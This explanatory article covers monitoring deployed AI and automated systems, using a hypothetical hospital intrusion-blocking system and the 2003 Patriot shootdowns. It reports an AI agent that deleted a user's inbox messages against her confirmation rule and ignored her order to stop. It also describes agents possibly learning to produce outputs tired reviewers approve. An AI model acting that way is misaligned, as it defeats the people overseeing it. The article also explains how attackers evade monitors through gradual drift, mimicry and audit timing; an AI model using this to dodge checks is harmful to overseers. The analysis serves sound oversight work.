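A steady alert rate doesn't show that a model is accurate either, because counting alerts can't reveal the patients it missed. Researchers checked the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), they found sepsis in 2,552 of them, and the model had missed 67% of these cases. Part of the shortfall may be because the researchers defined sepsis differently from the developer, whose definition was based on treatment.

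Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's AUROC (the probability that it scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it) ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Its performance varied considerably between institutions, and many alerts were false. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally. Monitoring needs those local figures as a baseline, because a hospital that compared its error rate with another institution's could mistake a long-standing difference for a new problem.

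### Auditing ten sessions a day

Suppose the staff at the hospital with the blocking system pick ten of each day's unblocked sessions at random and find out who was at the other end, for example by asking the pump manufacturer whether one of its technicians had connected. Every ten days, they raise an alarm if at least two of the 100 sessions they audited were hostile.

At approval, 2.5 of about 943 unblocked sessions a day are hostile, so 100 audits find 0.27 hostile sessions on average. After the attackers change their method, 30 of about 970 are hostile, and 100 audits find 3.1 on average. If the audits are always right, the number of finds approximately follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ finds, the chance of at least two is:

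P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

This gives about a 3% chance of a false alarm per ten-day window before the change and about an 81% chance of detection after it. The audits also resolve the ambiguity in the number of blocks. If blocks had halved because attackers lost interest in the hospital, the chance of an alarm would be only about 0.5%.

If the change happens at the start of a window, about 300 hostile sessions still pass before staff count what the audits have found. In the 19% of cases where the audits find fewer than two, another 300 pass before the next count.

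The staff could shorten the delay by auditing 100 sessions every day. They would then have an 81% chance of detecting the change on the first day, after about 30 hostile sessions had passed. But this is ten times the work, and because they would run the test every day instead of every ten days, the same limit of two finds would lead to about 11 false alarms a year instead of one.

Even one test every ten days adds up to 36 a year. The staff can reduce false alarms by requiring more finds, but then they are also more likely to miss a real change:

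| Hostile finds needed in 100 audits | False-alarm chance per window | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting the change in the first full window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 66% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 9% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 37% |

A limit of two is reasonable here if a false alarm leads only to a closer investigation. If every alarm shut down the blocking system, the hospital would probably want a higher limit.

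These figures all assume that auditors recognise every hostile session, but an intruder with a technician's password may look exactly like the technician. If auditors recognise only half of the hostile sessions, the chance of detection with a limit of two falls from 81% to about 46%.

### Risk monitoring

The hospital's rule starts over with every window, so the overall chance of a false alarm keeps growing. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced risk monitoring, which limits that chance over the whole period of use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains how the method works and extends it.

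Before deployment, the staff estimate the system's error rate from checked cases. The estimate could be too low by luck, so they calculate an upper bound, *U*₀, which the true rate is unlikely to exceed. They also choose a tolerance, ε, for the deterioration they are willing to accept. Once the system is in use, they keep checking cases and estimate the running error rate, which is the average since the first day. Because this estimate could be too high by luck, they calculate a lower bound for it, *L*(*t*), at each time *t*. They raise an alarm when:

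*L*(*t*) > *U*₀ + ε

Risk monitoring uses a cautious lower bound, *L*(*t*), which has only a small chance of *ever* exceeding the true running rate, however often anyone looks. An ordinary lower bound might have a 5% chance of being wrong on any one day, so staff who looked at it daily for a year would probably see an error. With the more cautious bound, the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole life is at most the chance that *U*₀ is wrong plus the chance that *L*(*t*) is ever wrong. This holds for any pattern of shifts, as long as the checked cases are a fair sample of what the system is processing at the time.

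The method needs a good baseline, which requires checking many cases when errors are rare. One simple bound, Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*) to the estimate, where *n* is the number of checked cases and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 1,000 checked sessions and δ of 5%, it adds 3.9 percentage points, which is more than the hospital's whole change from 0.3% to 3.1% of unblocked sessions. Bounds that suit rare errors are much tighter. If the staff found three hostile sessions among 1,000, an exact binomial bound would put the true rate at no more than about 0.8%.

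The running average also responds slowly to a change that comes late. Suppose the hospital tolerates one extra percentage point of hostile sessions among those it lets through. If attackers change their method after ten days, the true running average exceeds that limit on the sixth day of the new attacks. If they change it after 90 days, the average exceeds the limit only on the 50th day of the new attacks, because the 90 earlier days lower it. By then about 1,500 hostile sessions have passed. This calculation assumes that the staff know the true rates.

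Zhang and colleagues chose the running average because they want to detect lasting deterioration rather than a brief lapse. They note that other methods test the current error rate with similar guarantees. One of those methods, or a rule based on recent windows, seems better for a hospital whose attackers may change at any time.

### Prediction-powered monitoring

Most of the cost of risk monitoring lies in checking cases. Prediction-powered monitoring, the extension that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a second model's guesses about cases that nobody has checked. It then uses the checked cases to correct for that model's mistakes:

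estimated error rate = model's figure for the unchecked cases + (people's figure − model's figure) for the checked cases

In the hospital, a second model might class 5% of the unblocked sessions over ten days as hostile. Among the 100 sessions that staff audited, it classed six as hostile, but the staff found only three. The model evidently overestimates the rate, by three percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate is 5% + (3% − 6%) = 2%. The audits alone would have given 3%.

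The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, because the cases people check reveal its bias. A good model makes the estimate vary less between samples, which allows a tighter lower bound and an earlier alarm. If the model's guesses have little to do with the truth, they add noise and can delay the alarm, so the method weights them by how well they have matched people's labels so far.

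Both experiments used one checked case and 15 unchecked ones at each time step. In one experiment, a network classified images as the researchers gradually added noise to them, and a larger network supplied the guesses. In the other, a small language model answered exam questions that suddenly became harder.

| Experiment | Error rate exceeds the limit | Alarm with checked cases only | Alarm with predictions added |
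|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Question answering | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The predictions shortened the delay by about 20% in the image task and 12% in the question-answering task. Better predictions shortened it more. Across five labelling models in the question-answering task, the average alarm came at step 509 with a small open model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. A third method, which used no checked cases, never raised an alarm in the image task.

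The saving is useful but modest. After the error rate crossed the limit, the prediction-powered monitor still needed about 160 checked cases to raise an alarm in the image task and about 220 in the other. The hospital's staff would take 16 and 22 days to audit that many sessions, though this comparison is rough because errors are rarer at the hospital than in the experiments. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life, and allowing a smaller chance would have delayed the alarms.

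If the hospital's second model was also trained to treat the maintenance connection as trustworthy, it would class those intruders as harmless, and staff would have to rely almost entirely on their own audits to detect the change.

### Small changes and new traffic

A monitor that finds a large change within days can miss a small one for months. Suppose the number of hostile sessions that get through only doubles, from 2.5 to 5 a day. The hospital's audits then have about a 10% chance of raising an alarm in each window, so the staff would wait about 100 days on average for an alarm.

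Priye and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested a monitor on their request-sorting models under the shift in which requests stay the same but their meaning changes. The monitor labelled 5% of the traffic and tested for a change at 40 checkpoints, with a correction to limit false alarms from repeated testing. At a shift severity of 2.5%, the monitor detected only 11.3% of cases within 2,000 probes. Meanwhile, the system had acted on the affected requests, and a later alarm could not undo those actions.

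These figures depend on the number of labels and the permitted rate of false alarms, so they do not set a general limit on detection. They suggest that a hospital should decide in advance how small a change it needs to detect, then calculate how many audits that requires.

Alarm thresholds can also fail on new traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a language model's restrictions. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged about 12% to 27%, depending on the language model. False alarms from Leong's monitor also rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic like that in production. If the hospital's false-alarm chance rose by the same factor, from 3% to 16% per window, staff would get nearly six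 false alarms a year and might stop taking them seriously.

Both papers recommend recalibrating the threshold on realistic traffic. This is difficult in a hospital because someone has to make sure that the new sample contains no undetected intruders. Otherwise, the monitor will treat their sessions as normal.

A detector can raise many false alarms even if it has a high AUROC, the measure developers often use to summarise performance. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, built a monitor for a robot-control model that reads the model's internal activity. It reached an AUROC of 0.972 in separating the moments shortly before a failure from earlier ones. When they set a threshold and ran the robot with an undisturbed camera, the monitor still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per trial. Some of those warnings may have been justified,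 because the robot failed 43 of 100 undisturbed trials, but an operator would still have had to respond to about three warnings per trial on average. Because a trial contains many steps, a threshold that only a few per cent of steps exceed can produce a warning in almost every trial.

### When attackers respond to the monitor

The statistical guarantees limit false alarms, but they do not ensure that the monitor will detect an adversary trying to evade it. An attacker who suspects that the hospital watches for sudden changes or unusual traffic can change their behavior gradually or try to imitate ordinary traffic.

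A monitor that keeps updating its baseline is especially likely to miss slow change, because each small step becomes part of the baseline for the next. Leong avoids this by comparing new scores with a fixed reference from before deployment. But a fixed reference becomes outdated, so harmless changes in the hospital would eventually set off alarms. The staff can keep the original reference, add newer ones only after checking them, and compare current sessions with all of them.

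Random selection makes the audits harder to evade. If the staff always checked the first ten sessions of the day, an attacker who learned this could wait until the eleventh. When every unblocked session has the same chance of an audit, an attacker can't avoid audits by choosing when to attack. Attackers can still lower their risk by attacking less often, but that also limits the harm they can do.

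Outside reports help because attackers cannot control what other victims have noticed. Suppose the pump manufacturer warns its customers that someone has stolen its technicians' passwords. The staff could then spend all ten of a day's audits on the maintenance connection. In the hospital's changed future, about 29 of the 50 daily hostile sessions use that route. If the real technicians account for another 29 sessions there, half of the sessions on the connection are hostile. Ten audits would find five hostile sessions on average, with a more than 99% chance of finding at least two, so the staff would have their answer in a day. They would still need to resume the random audits the next morning, because the warning covers only the route that the manufacturer knows about.

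## Human intervention while the system runs

An alarm helps the hospital only if somebody can act on it before the harm becomes permanent. The analyst on duty also has to handle individual blocks, most of which will not have set off an alarm. How well she can do this depends on how the hospital arranges her work, how long she has for each case and how many cases reach her.

### Four ways to intervene

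| Arrangement | In the hospital | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | The analyst confirms every block before it takes effect | The session continues |
| Veto window | A pending block appears on the analyst's screen, and she has a set time to cancel it | The block takes effect |
| Supervision of overall behaviour | The analyst watches the stream of blocks and can pause blocking on a ward | Blocking continues |
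| Later review | The head of security reads the logs and changes the settings | The settings stay as they are |

When an analyst at the hospital must approve each block, a person judges every one, but an intruder stays connected while the analyst decides. Someone who supervises the system's overall behaviour doesn't judge each block, and so has time to notice that blocks are increasing on one ward. Someone who reviews the log later can't affect the sessions in it, but can compare hundreds of them.

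In practice, people combine these arrangements. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. The developers set controls in advance, planned tasks with the agent, watched it live and reviewed its work afterwards. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends choosing the arrangement by the kind of action, with a confirmation step for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope. The hospital could likewise let the system block office computers by itself but require approval before it cuts off a ward device.

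### The time condition

A person can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Suppose the system cuts off an infusion pump from the network. The analyst takes ten minutes to restore the connection: two to notice the block, six to identify the device and telephone the ward, one to decide and one to lift the block. That is soon enough if the pump can safely run on its last settings for 15 minutes, but too late if a nurse has to change the dose within five. Better judgement would not help the analyst in the second case, so the hospital would need another solution, such as a control that lets the nurse lift the block.

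A veto window must last at least ten minutes for the analyst to be able to use it, and it must end before the intruder does lasting damage, because the session continues in the meantime. A ten-minute window works if the intruder needs 30 minutes to copy the patient records. If he needs only five, the system has to block at once, and the analyst can only lift wrong blocks afterwards.

Air defence can leave far less time for a person to intervene. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drones destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Human vs. Machine*. *Human vs. Machine* argues that in a mass attack, more people can die if the interceptors wait for approval than if they act within fractions of a second under rules people set beforehand.

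The last step, acting, can fail even when the person is quick. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

When the blocking system lets an intruder through, detecting the intrusion is the slowest step. The hospital's audits may take ten days or more to reveal a new method of attack, but the intruder can copy the records in 30 minutes, so later review can protect only the records that haven't been copied yet.

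### The workload condition

Reviewers also need enough time for all their cases together:

cases per hour × minutes per case ≤ reviewers' available minutes per hour

At approval, the hospital's system makes 57 blocks a day, or about 2.4 an hour. If the analyst spends eight minutes on each one after noticing it, this takes an average of 19 minutes per hour. Reviewing all 1,000 suspicious sessions a day would take 333 minutes of work per hour, so the hospital would need six analysts on duty day and night.

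Some hours are busier than these averages. One analyst cannot finish eight blocks in an hour, and if blocks arrive independently, eight or more will arrive in an hour about once every two weeks. Bursts of attacks would make this more frequent. A backlog also leaves less time to meet the first condition. When seven blocks arrive at once, the analyst starts on the last one 48 minutes late, after the 15 minutes for a pump have passed.

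Ukraine's Avengers platform searches drone and camera footage for enemy assets and can identify up to 12,000 a week, The Cipher Brief reports. That averages one every 50 seconds, though this is not a measured review time. People validate the targets, but the article doesn't give the number of reviewers. If each review took five minutes, six people would have to be on duty at all times, which an army could presumably arrange. The concern in the article that exhausted analysts will "rubber-stamp" the recommendations is therefore reasonable, but the volume alone doesn't prove that they do.

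In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. This is a sensible way to save time, but it won't find errors of a kind that nobody has seen before.

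### What an overseer needs

Even an overseer with plenty of time may be unable to help. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button provides only a "pseudo-option".
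- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone else's interests.

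All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On this account, a person who meets the first three is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

At the hospital, the telephone call between the nurse and the analyst matters so much because the nurse knows about the patient and the analyst can restore the pump's connection.

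The hospital can also undermine the analyst's intentions without meaning to. If it judges her by the number of intruders she stops, she has a reason to leave doubtful blocks in place. Sterz and colleagues warn that requiring a report after every override could have a similar effect, although having to explain their decisions may also make people more attentive.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when the analyst ignores a session the system let through. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as Patriot missile crews did in 2003. The analyst would make an error of commission if she confirmed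 a block after a nurse had told her the pump was in use.

Familiarity with a system can make the bias worse. In 2016, shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company's president tested the feature. He admitted in an email that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. Kahn and colleagues argue that training, interface design and an organisation's rules all affect the bias, so telling people to pay attention is not enough.

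Relying on a good system is often rational, so the habit is hard to break. At approval, 83% of the hospital's blocks are correct. An analyst who confirmed every one without looking would therefore usually be right and would save more than seven hours of work a day.

### Experiments with people who oversee AI agents

In the laboratory, people have missed most errors that nothing drew to their attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

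Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five, so a hospital that asked its analysts how confident they were would learn little about what they had missed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more defects.

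Attention may also fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The samples are small, and the overall resolution rates before and after a visible failure were almost the same (39% and 40%). If the pattern is real, the analyst will be least alert after a quiet stretch, which is what attackers produce when they get past the system.

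Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the rise, since every participant received this feedback. The share resolved also varied with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers.

Yan tested whether people could protect themselves better by approving every action or by setting rules in advance. 113 US residents from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

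| | Approve every action | A model decides which actions need approval | Set own rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests for approval per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who had to approve or reject each action spent about eight seconds on each and let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions. Others set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This added little protection because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about.

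Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 allowed the assistant to telephone the airport and confirm a flight. This counted as overreach, although many travellers might welcome it. Nothing real was at stake, and Yan assigned some participants to the rules group non-randomly. The result is better evidence that approval is an unreliable filter than that one arrangement is best.

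A clearer display doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. The last tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A hospital that chose its analyst's screen by speed and user satisfaction could easily pick one that made her more confident but no more accurate.

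### Three months of reviewing

Experiments that last an hour or two cannot show what oversight is like as a regular job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far too many to review live, so each tutor read at least five conversations a week afterwards and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

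The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their comments changed anything. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save conversations for later
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- an inbox with responses to the tutors' comments
- messages from tutors to students
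- a revision of the assistant's instructions based on the tutors' comments so far

The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. They still doubted whether the work mattered, because their comments had changed the assistant only once. They also contradicted each other about what good behaviour was, because nobody had decided what the assistant should do. The researchers conclude that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss one, but someone responsible for the system has to choose it.

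The study had eight tutors, who used the new interface for about three weeks, so it cannot measure how much each change helped. It also examined how the work felt, not how many errors the tutors caught. Making the work more enjoyable can conflict with catching errors. If the hospital's analysts chose the most interesting sessions to audit, they would probably enjoy the work more, but the hospital could no longer use the audits to estimate how many intruders got through, because the sessions would not be a random sample.

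### Do agents push people out of the loop?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Agents produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than a person can follow them, and repeated requests for approval lead people to stop reading what they approve. People who no longer do the underlying work also lose the skill to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

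They add that a feedback loop may form if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them. The agents may then learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper answers that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they must authorise as it works. A second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The paper replies that explanations can themselves be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. A third is that better-aligned systems will need less supervision. The paper questions whether training on human preferences can achieve this if the people who supply the preferences are no longer checking carefully.

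Short experiments clearly show that people miss errors, but they do not show that overseeing agents caused this weakness. In the programming experiment, people who often used AI agents were no worse at resolving silent defects than people who rarely did, and feedback seemed to help. With only 36 participants, that experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and it could not track changes in skill over years. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis that the paper does not test.

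Many of the proposed remedies would be worthwhile even if the decline is smaller than Mitchell and colleagues fear. They include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits when an output is approved. An organisation can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate their staff.

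### Context and blame

The best reason for runtime review is that the reviewer may know things the designers could not have known. The analyst can call a ward about a pump, or find out that an unusual burst of traffic comes from a clinic that opened that morning. Engineers writing the classification criteria a year earlier could not have accounted for the new clinic.

If the hospital left her no time to ask such questions, she could still be blamed. On a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux discussed what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. His example was two Boeing crashes that people first blamed on the pilots, although an automated system had kept pushing the nose down. He also noted that people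 tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop, and that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

People seem to notice when their role is only nominal. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. Under Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, an analyst with 15 seconds per block and no way to reach the ward would lack epistemic access, so she would not be morally responsible for a wrong block, though the people who set her workload might be.

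An organisation can check whether its oversight has become a formality. The Cipher Brief suggests treating approval rates near 100% under heavy load as a warning sign and limiting how many priority alerts one person receives. A high approval rate can also mean that the system is good, so someone has to re-examine a sample of the approved cases to tell. Laux similarly argues that two pages of training instructions may satisfy a checklist, but only a test afterwards would show whether the overseer can use them.

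### Changes that no single case reveals

An analyst could judge every block correctly and still miss that attackers had changed their method. In an eight-hour shift, she would see about ten blocks instead of about 19, with three wrong ones in both cases, and she would not see the ten or so intruders who got through.

Even if she saw one of those sessions, it could look like a technician's. The change is visible only if someone counts the sessions on the pump manufacturer's maintenance connection and finds that they have risen from 29 a day to 58. Three analysts working successive shifts might each see a third of the increase and not find it unusual.

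They need information that does not come from the blocking system. A call to the manufacturer would establish whether its technicians had really connected 58 times. For individual cases, the analyst could record her own judgement before seeing the system's score. Sterz and colleagues note that making people think about a case first seems to reduce the influence of the machine's answer, though people like such systems less.

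The hospital should also make the ten random audits of unblocked sessions part of an analyst's daily work. At 20 minutes each they take 200 minutes, and reviewing the 57 blocks takes another 456. Keeping one analyst on duty around the clock provides 1,440 minutes, so the work fits. If the hospital mixed the audits into the analyst's queue without labels, she could not assume that the system had classified every session in it as hostile. Planted test sessions would show how many intruders she recognises, which strongly affects how soon the audits can reveal a new method. The statistical monitors can then combine the results from all shifts.

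Finally, whoever discovers the pattern must be able to act on it. An analyst who is only allowed to lift or impose single blocks would have to block the intruders on the maintenance connection one at a time. If she had to wait three days for permission to close the connection, nearly 90 more hostile sessions would get through.

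## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers supervising the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had at most about a minute to question a classification, and some had no good way to consult anyone else. In less than two weeks, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

A Patriot battery has a radar that tracks objects in the air, a computer that classifies them, and launchers that fire interceptor missiles. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. But its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

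### The two shootdowns

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the first case. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

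On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from the Karbala area in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to US Central Command, which ran the war, a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The centre ordered a launch, and two interceptors killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

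*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account of the launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders told units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. When an apparent missile track appeared, the battalion's officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. Hawley believes that radar interference had created a false track and that the interceptor, finding no missile there, homed in on the F/A-18.

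According to Central Command's summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (an unofficial repost of a news report), the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and soldiers broke the procedure for doing so. That wording fits Hawley's version better than it fits a deliberate order to fire.

According to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. Eleven cases are too few to give a reliable long-run error rate, but the Army was concerned enough to order Hawley's study.

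The Defense Science Board counts three incidents because it includes one in which an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired at it. The aircraft was an F-16, and nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Patriot did not fire, so this case is not one of the 11 engagements, but it shows that aircrews had trouble recognising Patriots, in addition to the trouble Patriot units had recognising aircraft.

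### Design time: broad criteria and an automatic mode

Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met those criteria. The British inquiry concluded that they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

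The threat from anti-radiation missiles was small. Aircraft usually launch them, and Iraq's air force was not flying, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* points out. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* lists only ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile among Iraq's weapons. Broad criteria still had a purpose, because if Iraq had secretly bought an unfamiliar missile, narrow criteria might have missed it and left the crew exposed to attack. The designers faced the same choice as the hospital when it sets its alarm threshold, but their criteria had to cover every possible war.

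The other important design decision concerned who fires. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot shoots only if an operator authorises it (the operator is "in the loop"). In automatic mode, it shoots unless an operator stops it (the operator is "on the loop"). A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot mattered far less than a missed warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

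The Army knew some of this. When it first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. Attitudes changed after 1991, when crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles with apparent success. Hawley (2007) adds that operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the findings did not reach the people who trained the crews. Nobody tested the shared assumption that operators would make up for the computer's mistakes.

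### Deployment: a missing radio, loose rules and rote drills

The battery that shot down the Tornado was operating without its communications suite, which was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry thought they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had that picture.

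The poor connection may also explain why the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could interrogate aircraft only in the encrypted Mode 4, and the Tornado did not respond. The inquiry's most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault, so they had no reason to use the procedure for aircraft without working IFF. Mode 1 might have allowed the battery to identify the Tornado, unless the same failure had disabled that too.

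Planners outside the battery also contributed by writing return procedures that did not account for where the Patriots stood and which way their missiles pointed. The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights exactly.

The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence at anything the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, without requiring any other evidence. The inquiry found these rules too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

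Training made the crew more likely to use that permission. The soldiers had completed their training, but it concentrated on generic threats and gave little attention to Iraq's weapons or to false alarms. According to Hawley, the Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. He also says that the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991 and often put inexperienced people in key positions. These choices look more like attempts to save money than responses to a changed threat.

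### Runtime: a minute or less

A Patriot display shows friendly, hostile and unidentified objects as icons moving across a digital map. Each icon shows the computer's conclusion, and an operator needs other information to check it. The crew tracking the Tornado had the symbol for an anti-radiation missile and an unanswered IFF signal. The missing reply was one of the reasons the computer had assigned that symbol, so it was not separate evidence that the symbol was correct.

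The crew had about one minute according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to Hawley (2007). The two sources may be measuring from different moments, perhaps the first track and the final classification, but neither explains its figure. A call through the neighbouring battery might have been possible in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since its flight path was about to change and the system would then have reclassified it. But a crew that waits while a real missile approaches can die. It is hard to ask soldiers to work out the right delay at that moment, particularly when they have been trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their commanders could have decided beforehand how long a battery should hold fire when it had no contact with headquarters and Iraq had no aircraft in the air.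 *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed the rules and procedures.

More people were involved in the F/A-18 case, and they made each other more certain. According to Central Command's summary, the matching reports left the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two batteries of the same type, with similar radars and software, only weakly confirm each other's readings, just as a second copy of the hospital's blocking system would only weakly confirm the first. An air controller who knew where the two jets were could have provided a more independent check.

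An Army board recommended reprimanding the battalion officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and a Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A safeguard is poor if it depends on one person remembering the mode of every battery.

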